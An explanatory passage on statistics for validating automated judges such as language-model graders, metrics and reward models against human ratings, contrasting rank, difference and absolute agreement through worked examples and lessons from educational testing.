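# Rank agreement and absolute agreement in validating automated proxies for human judgment

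## What does it mean for an automated judge to agree with people?

An automated judge is a program that scores the output of other programs in place of human raters. Machine translation researchers have long used metrics that compare a translation with a reference translation. A newer kind of judge is a large language model prompted to grade an answer. Other judges include classifiers that label a text as toxic or harmless, and reward models, which give each answer a number that developers can use to train a language model. The model or pipeline being evaluated is the *system*, and a single output, such as one answer or one translated segment, is an *item*.

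People use automated judges because human rating is slow and expensive. For *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) needed human labels for the feedback that five language models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The labelling took an estimated 200 hours. New models appear every few weeks, and few developers can repeat this work for each one.

The saving is useful only if the judge's scores can stand in for human ones. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes an encouraging early result from Zheng and colleagues, who found that strong language-model judges reached over 80% agreement with human preferences on general chat tasks. Many researchers now assume this agreement without checking it. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of language-generation papers in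 which fewer than 8% of the studies using such a judge explicitly validated it against people.

Even a careful validation can mislead, because "the judge agrees with people" has several meanings, and a judge can satisfy one but fail another. The meaning depends on whether the comparison concerns single items or whole systems, and whether it concerns order, differences or absolute values.

### Items and systems

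An automated judge can agree with people at the item level, where both give the same verdict on one answer, or at the system level, where they agree about each system's average score over many answers. Someone filtering out a chatbot's bad answers needs the judge to be right about individual answers, but agreement on the averages is enough to decide which of two chatbots is better.

A judge that evaluates individual answers well does not necessarily rank systems well. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) ran 48 judges on answers from 63 systems and compared the resulting rankings with one built from human votes. The judges that did better on an existing item-level benchmark were not always better at ranking systems, though slight differences in the prompts between the two tests may explain part of the mismatch. An item-level score counts a judge's errors but doesn't show which systems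 they affect, so a judge that makes few errors can still misplace a system if most of those errors favour it.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) measured agreement on single comparisons and on system rankings using the same data. Five language-model judges re-judged 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. On single comparisons, every judge agreed only weakly with the voters, with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) between 0.05 and 0.30. The judges' rankings of the nine systems ranged from weak to strong agreement with the human ranking, with Kendall's tau (1 for identical order) between 0.17 and 0.89. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of 0.27 and a tau of 0.89, while Claude Opus 5.5 had a slightly lower kappa of 0.20 and a tau of 0.67. With only nine systems, that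 difference in tau amounts to four more pairs in the wrong order. Some of the weak agreement on single comparisons also comes from the voters, since each comparison has only one user's vote and another user might have voted differently.

### Order, differences and absolute values

Rank agreement means that the judge and the people put things in the same order. Agreement on differences means that a gap in the judge's scores corresponds to a gap of known size in human scores. Absolute agreement means that the judge and the people give the same values or labels. A bathroom scale that adds two kilograms to everyone gets the order and the differences right, but every weight it shows is wrong.

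Psychologists meet the same problem among human raters. Two people may agree on which faces are more attractive while one of them gives higher scores throughout. According to *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, how much this matters depends on the researcher's purpose. It does little harm when the researcher wants the highest- and lowest-rated faces, but selecting every face above a predefined score requires the raters to agree on the scores themselves.

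Automated judges can rank systems in nearly the same order and still give them very different scores. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) had six language models grade the same set of answers, written by 12 systems, to German law-exam cases. Each of the other five judges ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the main judge, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97. Yet with a pass mark of 50 points out of 100, the most severe judge passed 58% of the answers and the most lenient passed 88%. The judges also differed on how far apart the systems were. The strongest system led the weakest by about 32 points under the main judge and by 45 under Gemini 3.1 Pro.

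Those correlations compare the automated judges only with one another, but human reviewers also graded 15 of the machine-written answers. On these, the main judge's average was half a point below the reviewers' average, while the averages of the two most lenient judges were 17 and 18 points above the reviewers'. Fifteen answers is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps of 17 and 18 points.

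A judge in absolute agreement with people on every item also agrees with them on system averages. But it can match the averages while getting many items wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A judge that wrongly passes ten answers in a hundred and wrongly fails ten others still reports exactly the right pass rate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found something similar when they compared automated sentiment ratings on a seven-point scale with human ones. The average rating from TextBlob, a simple rule-based classifier, was off by only 0.02 points, against 0.07 for the language-model judges, even though TextBlob made larger errors on single sentences.

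### Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J

Many judges only pass or fail an output, and two numbers describe their errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of outputs people would pass that the judge also passes. *Specificity* is the share of outputs people would fail that the judge also fails.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares an automated judge of answers to legal questions with human raters. Both passed 61.2% of the answers and both failed 27.1%. The judge failed 10.8% that the raters passed, and passed 0.9% that the raters failed. The raters therefore passed 72.0% of the answers, and the judge passed 85% of those, a sensitivity of 0.85. The judge also failed 97% of the 28.0% that the raters failed, a specificity of 0.97. Overall agreement was 88.3%, and in almost all the disagreements the judge was stricter than the raters.

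Jain and colleagues found the opposite fault in the 14 language models they tested as judges of programming feedback. Most had a sensitivity above 0.96 and a specificity below 0.25, meaning that they recognised nearly all the valid feedback but also accepted most of the invalid feedback. Accuracy alone hid this problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with the experts more than 92% of the time.

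Sensitivity and specificity also determine the pass rate that a judge reports. Let θ be the share of a system's outputs that people would pass. The outputs that the judge passes are of two sorts: good ones that it passes rightly, which make up θ·sens of the total, and bad ones that it passes wrongly, which make up (1−θ)(1−spec). The share p that the judge passes is their sum:

p = θ·sens + (1−θ)(1−spec)

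Epidemiologists use the same identity for a fallible disease test, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* sets out, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. Collecting the terms in θ gives a more telling form:

p = (1−spec) + J·θ, where J = sens + spec − 1

J is Youden's J, a measure that W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for diagnostic tests. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad outputs at the same rate and so carries no information. It is negative when the judge passes bad outputs at a higher rate than good ones.

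The second form of the equation is a straight line with slope J. If people would pass 10 percentage points more of one system's outputs than of another's, the judge shows a gap of J times 10 points. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) use this property in *Balanced Accuracy* to argue that a judge for comparing models should be chosen by J, not accuracy. In one of their examples, two judges look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% are violations. One judge has an accuracy of 0.90 and a J of 0.49. The other has an accuracy of 0.85 but a J of 0.61, so it would show a larger share of any true difference between two models.

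The argument assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both systems. If it is more lenient towards one, the gap in pass rates reflects that leniency as well as any difference in quality.

### A lenient judge and four systems

Suppose people would pass 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of the answers from four systems, A, B, C and D, respectively. For every system, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.40, so it passes 98% of good answers and 60% of bad ones. Out of 100 answers from system A, it passes 49 of the 50 good ones and 30 of the 50 bad ones, and so reports a pass rate of 79%.

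| System | People would pass | Judge passes | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 79.0% | 29.0 points |
| B | 60% | 82.8% | 22.8 points |
| C | 70% | 86.6% | 16.6 points |
| D | 80% | 90.4% | 10.4 points |

These long-run rates put the systems in perfect order, though in a small sample neighbouring systems could change places by chance. The rates also understate the differences between systems. J is 0.98 + 0.40 − 1 = 0.38, so each true gap of 10 points shrinks to 3.8.

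The levels are too high for every system, but by different amounts, even though the judge's error rates stay the same. A weaker system produces more bad answers, so a lenient judge wrongly passes more of them. Lee and colleagues derive the share of good answers at which the two kinds of error cancel, θ = (1−spec)/(2−sens−spec). A judge overstates the quality of systems below that point and understates the quality of systems above it. For this judge the point is 96.8%, so it overstates the quality of nearly any system it is likely to evaluate.

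Now suppose a system is acceptable if at least 75% of its answers are good. Only D qualifies by human standards, but all four systems qualify comfortably by the judge's pass rates. A system with only 40% good answers would also qualify, because this judge would give it a pass rate of 75.2%.

J alone would not have revealed this. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a sensitivity of 0.838 and a specificity of 0.535, which gives a J of 0.37, almost the same as the lenient judge's. With those error rates, a judge would pass about 65, 69, 73 and 76% of the answers of A, B, C and D. The gaps shrink just as much, but only D clears the bar of 75%. This result is correct only by luck, because the judge's errors cancel at 74%, close to the bar. The same judge would wrongly reject D if the bar were 80% and wrongly accept A if it were 60%, judged by what people would decide.

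Ranking the four systems by the lenient judge's verdicts gives the same order as ranking them by human verdicts, but the judge's verdicts differ from the human ones on 31 of 100 answers from system A. Which kind of agreement matters depends on the decision at hand.

One such decision is choosing the better system. A team that must pick between C and D needs only their order, which this judge provides given enough answers.

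If the team also wants to report how much better D is, it needs human labels to estimate J. Without J, it can't convert the judge's 3.8-point difference into the corresponding 10-point difference in human approval.

A developer may instead train a model on the judge's scores. Training rewards individual answers, so ranking A, B, C and D correctly helps little. Six in ten bad answers would each earn the same reward as a good one.

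The last decision is whether a system scores high enough to release. This requires the scores themselves to be accurate, at least near the release threshold. With this judge, a team that wanted at least 75% good answers would release system A, even though people would reject half of its answers.

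## Which statistics measure order, and which measure level?

The lenient judge in the running example passes 79.0, 82.8, 86.6 and 90.4% of the answers from systems A, B, C and D, while people would pass 50, 60, 70 and 80%. From these numbers, a team could publish the judge's agreement with people as a perfect 1.0 using Kendall's tau, or as 0.18 using Lin's concordance coefficient, another common measure.

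To find out what a statistic measures, one can change the judge's scores, leave the human scores alone, and recalculate. If adding 20 points to every one of the judge's scores doesn't change the statistic, it can't show that a judge is 20 points too generous.

### Rank and linear correlation

Kendall's tau compares systems two at a time. A pair is concordant if the judge and the people put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among n systems, and no ties,

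τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

The four systems form six pairs, all concordant, so tau is 6/6 = 1. Machine translation researchers often use a closely related statistic, pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that a metric puts in the right order.

Spearman's rho replaces each score with its rank. If dᵢ is the difference between the judge's rank and the human rank for system i, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

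Here every dᵢ is 0, so rho is also 1. Both coefficients depend only on order, so they don't change if the judge's scores change but keep the same order. With four systems, even a perfect result is fairly weak evidence, because a judge that ordered the systems at random would have a 1 in 24 chance of getting a tau of 1.

Pearson's r uses the scores themselves. For human scores xᵢ and judge scores yᵢ, with averages x̄ and ȳ,

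r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

In the example, r = 190/√(500 × 72.2) = 1, because the judge's pass rates lie on the straight line p = 0.60 + 0.38θ. A judge with pass rates of 60, 61, 62 and 95% would still have a tau of 1, but its r would be 0.80, because those points don't lie on a straight line.

Adding a constant to the judge's scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, does not change Pearson's r, so r cannot detect general leniency. It is also a poor guide to the size of the gaps between scores. An r of 1 means that the judge's gaps are proportional to the human ones, but they could still be only 38% as large.

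### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) treats the judge's scores and people's scores as being on the same scale. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things rated. Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss published six formulas for it in 1979, and Kenneth McGraw and S. P. Wong extended the list to ten in 1996, according to *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*. The choice between formulas depends partly on whether one rater scoring consistently higher than another should count as error.

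Mondal, Candel and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models*, set out the underlying model for a study in which every rater scores everything once. The score that rater j gives to system i is

yᵢⱼ = μ + sᵢ + rⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall average, sᵢ is how far system i lies above or below it, rⱼ is how generous rater j is, and eᵢⱼ is whatever remains. The last three terms have variances σₛ², σᵣ² and σₑ². The two main forms of the ICC are

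consistency = σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₑ²)

absolute agreement = σₛ² / (σₛ² + σᵣ² + σₑ²)

They differ only in σᵣ², the variance due to generosity. To estimate them from n systems and k raters, one calculates three mean squares. MSS is k times the variance of the systems' averages, MSR is n times the variance of the raters' averages, and MSE measures the variation left over. Then

consistency ICC = (MSS − MSE) / [MSS + (k − 1)MSE]

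agreement ICC = (MSS − MSE) / [MSS + (k − 1)MSE + (k/n)(MSR − MSE)]

The running example has four systems and two raters, the people and the judge. MSS is 158.7, MSR is 776.2 and MSE is 32.0. The consistency ICC is therefore 126.7/190.7 = 0.66, and the agreement ICC is 126.7/562.8 = 0.23.

The consistency ICC depends on the spread of a judge's scores as well as their rank order, though Mondal and colleagues describe it as concerned with rank order. Adding a constant to the scores does not change it, but shrinking or stretching them does. The lenient judge therefore scores only 0.66 despite ranking the systems perfectly. When two raters' scores lie exactly on a line of slope J, the consistency ICC is 2J/(1 + J²), which is 0.66 for a J of 0.38. The example contains no random error, so its "error" term, the MSE of 32.0, comes entirely from the shrunken gaps between the judge's scores.

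Papers label intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) in two ways. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) explains that Shrout and Fleiss's ICC(2,1) is McGraw and Wong's ICC(A,1), the agreement form for a single rater, and that ICC(3,1) is ICC(C,1), the consistency form. A paper that reports only "ICC = 0.66" omits the most important detail, which is the form it used. Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating both, because a consistency value well above the agreement value shows that some raters are more generous than others. Educational testing makes a similar distinction between generalizability and dependability coefficients.

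The agreement form has a weakness when there is only one judge. The model above treats the raters as a random sample from a larger population, but a study that compares one judge with one set of human averages must estimate σᵣ² from a single difference in generosity. The result applies to that judge and is very weak evidence of how generous another would be.

### Lin's coefficient, squared error and limits of agreement

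Lawrence Lin proposed his concordance correlation coefficient in 1989 for comparing two sets of measurements. If sₓ² and s_y² are the variances of the human and judge scores and sₓᵧ is their covariance, it is

ρ_c = 2sₓᵧ / [sₓ² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

Lin's coefficient is 1 only if the two scores in every pair are identical. In the example it is 95/(125 + 18.05 + 388.09) = 0.18. The variances here are divided by n, as in Lin's definition; software that divides by n − 1 would give 0.22. With hundreds of items, the choice hardly matters, and Lin's coefficient is almost the same as the agreement ICC for two raters.

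Mean squared error is simpler: the average of (yᵢ − xᵢ)². For the lenient judge it is 436.1, and its square root is 20.9 percentage points. It also splits neatly into two parts, the squared difference between the averages and the variance of the individual differences:

436.1 = 19.7² + 48.0

The judge's average leniency accounts for 89% of the error. The rest comes from the judge being more lenient towards weak systems than strong ones.

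Martin Bland and Douglas Altman, two medical statisticians, popularised a method in the 1980s that keeps the direction of the error as well. It reports the average difference between two measurements and a range that should contain about 95% of the individual differences if they follow a normal distribution:

limits of agreement = d̄ ± 1.96·s_d

Here d̄ is the average difference and s_d is the standard deviation of the differences. For the lenient judge, the limits are 19.7 ± 15.7, or 4.0 to 35.4 points too high. Bland and Altman also plot each difference against the average of the two measurements. That plot would show the overstatement falling steadily from system A to system D, which the two limits alone don't show.

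To separate leniency from shrunken gaps, suppose there are two more judges. One adds 19.7 points to every human pass rate. The other matches the human average but shrinks the gaps between pass rates to 38% of their size, reporting 59.3, 63.1, 66.9 and 70.7%.

| Statistic | Lenient judge | Adds 19.7 points | Only shrinks gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall, Spearman and Pearson | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
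| Consistency ICC | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Agreement ICC | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Lin's coefficient | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Root mean squared error | 20.9 points | 19.7 points | 6.9 points |
| Average difference | +19.7 points | +19.7 points | 0 |
| Limits of agreement | 4.0 to 35.4 | 19.7 to 19.7 | −15.7 to 15.7 |

For the judge that only shrinks gaps, the agreement ICC is slightly higher than the consistency ICC. This is an artefact of having only four systems, which makes the estimate of σᵣ² negative. Comparing the two ICCs, as Liljequist and colleagues suggest, would therefore not reveal a problem with this judge, even though every gap between its scores is less than half the true gap.

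### Small errors and low agreement

ICCs and Lin's coefficient are ratios, so they depend on both the judge's errors and how much the rated items differ. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The agreement ICC between the students' and models' average scores for each item was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

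Li and colleagues conclude that the 0–5 scale works best overall. Its lead over 0–100 is small for a sample of 150 items, and two of the six benchmarks had their highest agreement on a different scale. Agreement varied much more between benchmarks than between scales. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC was 0.905 for STS-B, where raters score how similar two sentences are, and 0.517 for MT-Bench, which contains answers to open-ended questions. Yet the average gap between human and model scores was smaller on MT-Bench (8.5% of the scale) than on STS-B (10.2%).

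A judge can have a small error in points and still have a low ICC when most items deserve similar scores. If it gives every decent answer about 4 out of 5, it will seldom be far off, but it won't help find the better answers. A team that needs to sort individual answers should look at the ICC, while one that wants to know how far a typical score is from the human score should look at the error in points. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, the correlation between human and model scores was fairly high but the ICC was only 0.58, so the models apparently ordered the summaries better than they matched the human scores.

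These figures compare averages of several raters, which usually agree better than individuals do because some of their errors cancel. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC between a single model and the students' average ranged from 0.596 for Mistral-7B to 0.816 for GPT-4o. The agreement ICC for the average of k raters follows from the value for one:

ICC(A,k) = k·ICC(A,1) / [1 + (k − 1)·ICC(A,1)]

The students' panel had a reliability of 0.957, which by this formula corresponds to only about 0.65 for one student. Cronbach's alpha, a popular statistic in psychology, also describes the reliability of a whole panel. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* points out that alpha is the consistency ICC for an average of k raters, so it too is unaffected when one rater is more generous than another.

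### Cohen's kappa

For labels such as "pass" and "fail", the usual coefficient is Cohen's kappa. If pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

For system A, the lenient judge agrees with people on 69% of answers. People pass 50% of the answers and the judge passes 79%, so chance agreement is 0.50 × 0.79 + 0.50 × 0.21 = 0.50. Kappa is (0.69 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.38.

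Kappa measures absolute agreement. With labels coded as 0 and 1, it is the same as Lin's coefficient, and a judge that passes too many answers loses points for it. But it also changes with the base rate, the share of answers that are good. In terms of the judge's pass rate p and Youden's J,

κ = 2Jθ(1 − θ) / [θ(1 − p) + (1 − θ)p]

The table applies this to the lenient judge, whose sensitivity and specificity never change.

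| Good answers | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51.6% | 39.4% | 0.20 |
| 50% (system A) | 69.0% | 50.0% | 0.38 |
| 60% (system B) | 74.8% | 56.6% | 0.42 |
| 70% (system C) | 80.6% | 64.6% | 0.45 |
| 80% (system D) | 86.4% | 74.2% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 97.4% | 96.7% | 0.23 |

Someone who compared these kappas without knowing the base rates might conclude that the judge assessed system D's answers more reliably than A's. A widely used scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977 would label agreement "fair" for A and "moderate" for the other three. Sensitivity and specificity describe the judge's errors more directly, and a full table of human labels against judge labels lets readers calculate whichever statistic they need.

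A gap between raw agreement and kappa does not always mean that one label dominates. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies and inferred that one label dominated in a study where raw agreement was 0.80 but kappa was only 0.59. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 0.51. Two equally common labels would produce 0.50, so the gap alone is not evidence of an imbalance. The review's advice to interpret correlation and agreement separately is still sound.

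With more than two ordered labels, plain kappa treats a near miss as no better than a complete mismatch. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight:

κ_w = 1 − Σwᵢⱼoᵢⱼ / Σwᵢⱼeᵢⱼ

Here oᵢⱼ is the share of items that one rater puts in category i and the other in category j, eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the penalty for that disagreement. The usual penalties are the distance between the categories, |i − j|, or its square. With squared distances, weighted kappa again equals Lin's coefficient.

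*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) uses kappa as a second test for judges that have already passed a correlation test. Fifty-four language models scored 1,994 answers from question-answering systems by comparing each with a correct answer. Three trained annotators did the same, giving 0, 0.5 or 1. The first test required a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, and 36 models passed. The second required a model's average kappa with the annotators to be no more than one standard deviation below the annotators' average kappa with one another, and 27 models passed both.

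The researchers justify the second test with an imagined judge that scores every answer about 0.3 points too low. Such a judge might have a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. The argument is correct, but none of the 54 real models behaved like this. The nine that passed the first test and failed the second had correlations between 0.800 and 0.823, while every model that passed both had at least 0.826. A correlation threshold of 0.825 alone would have selected the same 27 models.

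Kappa made no practical difference to the selection here. One likely reason is that the judges had a correct answer to compare with and a three-point scale, which left them little room to be lenient. Judges of longer, more open-ended work, such as the German law exams in *BenGER*, have more room. The kappa threshold in *Judge's Verdict* is also less reliable than it looks, because three annotators form only three pairs from which to calculate a standard deviation.

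### Ties and ceiling effects

Rank coefficients become harder to interpret when a judge gives many items the same score. If the lenient judge rounded its pass rates to the nearest 5%, it would report 80, 85, 85 and 90%, and systems B and C would tie. Five pairs would be concordant and one tied. The formula above, known as tau-a, counts the tied pair in the denominator and gives 5/6 = 0.83. A common alternative, tau-b, adjusts for ties:

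τ_b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + Tₓ)(C + D + T_y)]

Tₓ is the number of pairs tied only in the human scores, and T_y is the number tied only in the judge's scores. Here tau-b is 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91. Leaving out the tied pairs would give 1.0. All of these values are correct, so a paper needs to state which one it reports.

Ceiling effects cause ties on a larger scale. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of helping 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap use AI. In Task A, pairs of employees wrote a plan for adopting AI. In Task B, each employee drafted a response to concerns about it. GPT-4o-mini graded the documents out of 22 points for Task A and 20 for Task B. To check the grades, the researchers obtained two human ratings for each of 61 documents.

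| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade from the judge | 13.8 | 17.3 |
| Average grade from people | 9.6 | 11.8 |
| Average difference | +4.2 | +5.5 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Agreement ICC | 0.61 | 0.48 |

This validation is more informative than most because it reports both order and level. For Task A, the judge put the documents in roughly the right order but scored them about four points too high. A reader might trust the grades themselves after seeing only the rho of 0.79, or reject a judge that is useful for ranking after seeing only the bias.

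Two entries in the study's tables need caution. The text presents the overall ICC of 0.56 as agreement between the judge and people, but the table does not label which raters it compares. The ICC for Task A is at least plausible. If human and judge grades both varied by about 6 points, as the judge's grades did across the whole experiment, a correlation near 0.79 and a bias of 4.2 points would give an ICC of about 0.63. The same table lists overall weighted kappas of −0.40 and −0.21 between the judge and individual raters. Negative values would mean that they disagreed more than they would by chance, which is very hard to reconcile with rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.58. A calculation error is the most likely explanation, and readers should disregard those kappas.

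The lower rho for Task B is partly due to a ceiling effect. Across the whole experiment, the judge gave full marks to 68% of the Task B documents. If the validation sample was similar, about 46% of all pairs of documents were tied at 20 points. Even if the judge ordered every other pair perfectly and people gave no tied scores, tau-a could not exceed 0.54, tau-b about 0.73, and Spearman's rho about 0.83. The observed rho of 0.58 is therefore closer to the best possible value than it seems. That does not make the judge more useful, since it still can't distinguish among the two thirds of documents that received full marks.

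The experiment compared groups of employees, so a bias of the same size in every group would cancel out. Farach and colleagues tested for this and found no significant difference in bias between the groups (p = 0.18 for Task A and 0.12 for Task B). With only 61 documents, however, the tests could easily have missed a moderate difference. Separately, a group that improves on work already graded at the 20-point maximum can't receive a higher grade.

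### Are ratings only ordinal?

Some researchers would use rank coefficients alone, because ratings such as "poor", "fair" and "good" have an order but no known spacing. The psychologist S. S. Stevens called such scales ordinal in 1946. On a five-point scale, the step from 3 to 4 may represent more or less quality than the step from 4 to 5. Pearson's r, the ICC, Lin's coefficient, mean squared error and kappa with the usual weights all treat those steps as equal. Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau avoid this assumption, so they are a sensible choice for correlating ratings of single items.

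The level of a rating matters even when the spacing between categories is unknown. If a rubric defines 4 as "minor errors only" and 5 as "no errors", a judge that gives 5 to answers that people give 4 is wrong, whatever numbers stand for the two categories. Researchers may renumber an ordinal scale as long as they do it the same way for the judge and the people. This does not change the share of exact matches, unweighted kappa, or the share of items that the judge rates higher than people do. The last of these is a simple check for leniency.

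Even rank coefficients depend on the spacing between rating values when they are used to compare systems, because researchers usually average the item ratings before ranking the systems. Suppose one system's four answers all receive a 3, while another's receive 1, 1, 4 and 5. The first system has the higher average, 3 against 2.75. If the five possible ratings were given the values 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, their order would stay the same, but the second system would have the higher average, 10.75 against 9.

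Pass rates are counts of answers, so the spacing of categories doesn't affect them.

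## What did educational testing learn about ranking people and applying a standard?

Educational testers distinguished ranking people from checking them against a standard long before anyone used automated judges. A university with 100 places needs to find the 100 best applicants, while a driving examiner needs to know whether a candidate can drive safely, regardless of how well others drive. In 1963 the psychologist Robert Glaser called these two uses of a score norm-referenced and criterion-referenced measurement, and testers still use those terms.

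### Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced scores

A *norm-referenced* interpretation compares a test taker with other test takers, for example by placing her at the 98th percentile. A *criterion-referenced* interpretation compares her with a defined skill or body of knowledge. James Popham, an early researcher on criterion-referenced testing, describes its history in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an article for teachers. Glaser had tested bomber crews in the Second World War, when the armed forces wanted the best trainees for a limited number of places. He later worked on programmed instruction, whose designers revised their teaching materials until almost every student learned the content. Almost every student then scored near the top of the test, so teachers could learn very little from percentiles.

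Popham gives the example of a spelling test drawn from a list of 250 difficult words. A student who spells 90% of the test words correctly can probably spell about 90% of the list. The same score could put her at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how well the other students spell.

Popham insists that only an interpretation can be norm-referenced or criterion-referenced, because teachers can interpret the same test both ways. The same distinction applies to automated judges. The lenient judge's pass rates correctly show that system D is better than system A, but not whether either meets a standard of 75%.

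Glaser wrote of "an absolute standard of quality", but *Comments on criterion-referenced testing* points out that researchers had no agreed definition of a criterion-referenced test. Some took the criterion to be a level of performance, others the body of knowledge the test covers. According to Popham, most had settled on the body of knowledge by the end of the 1970s. A standard needs both, since "75% correct" means little until someone has specified the questions.

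### Relative and absolute error

Generalizability theory lets testers calculate how much error each kind of interpretation involves. It divides error by source, whereas older test theory put all error into a single term. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues published the theory's founding book in 1972, and Robert Brennan and Michael Kane added a coefficient for absolute interpretations in 1977 (Brennan, 2003, *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*).

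Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (1992) uses an invented writing test in which everyone writes on the same prompts and the same raters mark every essay. A pilot study estimates how much each source contributes to the variance of a single mark. Dividing that contribution by the number of prompts, the number of raters, or both, depending on the source, gives its contribution to the variance of a person's average over three prompts and two raters.

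| Source of variance | Single mark | Average over 3 prompts and 2 raters |
|---|---|---|
| People differ in writing ability | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Prompts differ in difficulty | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Raters differ in severity | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| People do better on some prompts than others | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Raters put people in different orders | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Raters are more severe on some prompts | 0.00 | 0.00 |
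| Everything else | 0.12 | 0.02 |

*Relative error* is the error in comparing people with one another. A difficult prompt or a severe rater lowers everyone's average equally, so neither affects the comparison. What remains is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.09. *Absolute error* is the error in a person's score itself. It also includes prompt difficulty and rater severity, which bring it to 0.12. Dividing the variance between people by that variance plus each error gives two coefficients:

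generalizability coefficient = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74

dependability coefficient (Φ) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.12) = 0.68

The same marks are therefore more reliable for ranking people than for measuring their level. The two coefficients extend the consistency and agreement forms of the intraclass correlation to several sources of error at once.

Rater severity contributes to relative error unless everyone has the same raters. If a severe rater marks one student's essays and a generous rater marks another's, the difference in severity can change the students' order. Similarly, if one judge scores one AI system and a different judge scores another, the scores are not safe to compare, even for ranking.

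The variances also show where extra effort would help most. Brennan describes a California science test in which students did practical tasks, such as identifying a rock. Raters hardly differed in severity, but students who did well on one task often did badly on another. With five tasks and three raters, each student received 15 marks and Φ was 0.70. Using ten tasks and one rater would raise Φ to 0.80 with only 10 marks per student.

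Both coefficients depend on how widely the tester wants to generalize. If the writing test will always use the same three prompts, and the tester draws conclusions only about those, the coefficients rise to 0.88 and 0.86. The marks are no more accurate, but the coefficients are higher because the claim is narrower. Likewise, a score on an AI benchmark with a fixed set of questions can be precise for those questions but much less precise as an estimate of performance on the questions users will ask.

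### Distance from the cut score

A pass or fail decision needs a *cut score*, the lowest score that passes. Brennan and Kane's coefficient for a cut score λ takes account of its distance from the average score μ:

Φ(λ) = [σ²(p) + (μ − λ)²] / [σ²(p) + (μ − λ)² + σ²(Δ)]

Here σ²(p) is the variance between people and σ²(Δ) is the absolute error variance. For the writing test, these are 0.25 and 0.12.

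| Distance between average and cut score | Φ(λ) | Standard error of a person's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 points | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 points | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 1 point | 0.91 | 0.35 |

The coefficient rises because a cut score far from the average leaves most people clearly on one side of it. The scores are no more accurate. Dziuban and Vickery (1973), in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, report the objection, raised against an earlier coefficient of the same kind, that a larger value does not imply a smaller standard error or a better decision about an individual. In every row of the table, someone whose true level is 0.1 points below the cut score has about a 39% chance of passing if errors follow a normal distribution.

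Kane later proposed dividing the typical error by the error that a decision can tolerate. An error of one ounce doesn't matter on a bathroom scale, he wrote, but it would be far too large on a laboratory scale for tissue samples. For a system near the release threshold, it is useful to compare the standard error with the system's distance from the threshold. A high coefficient for the whole group of systems is little help in judging that one.

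### The standards for automated essay scoring

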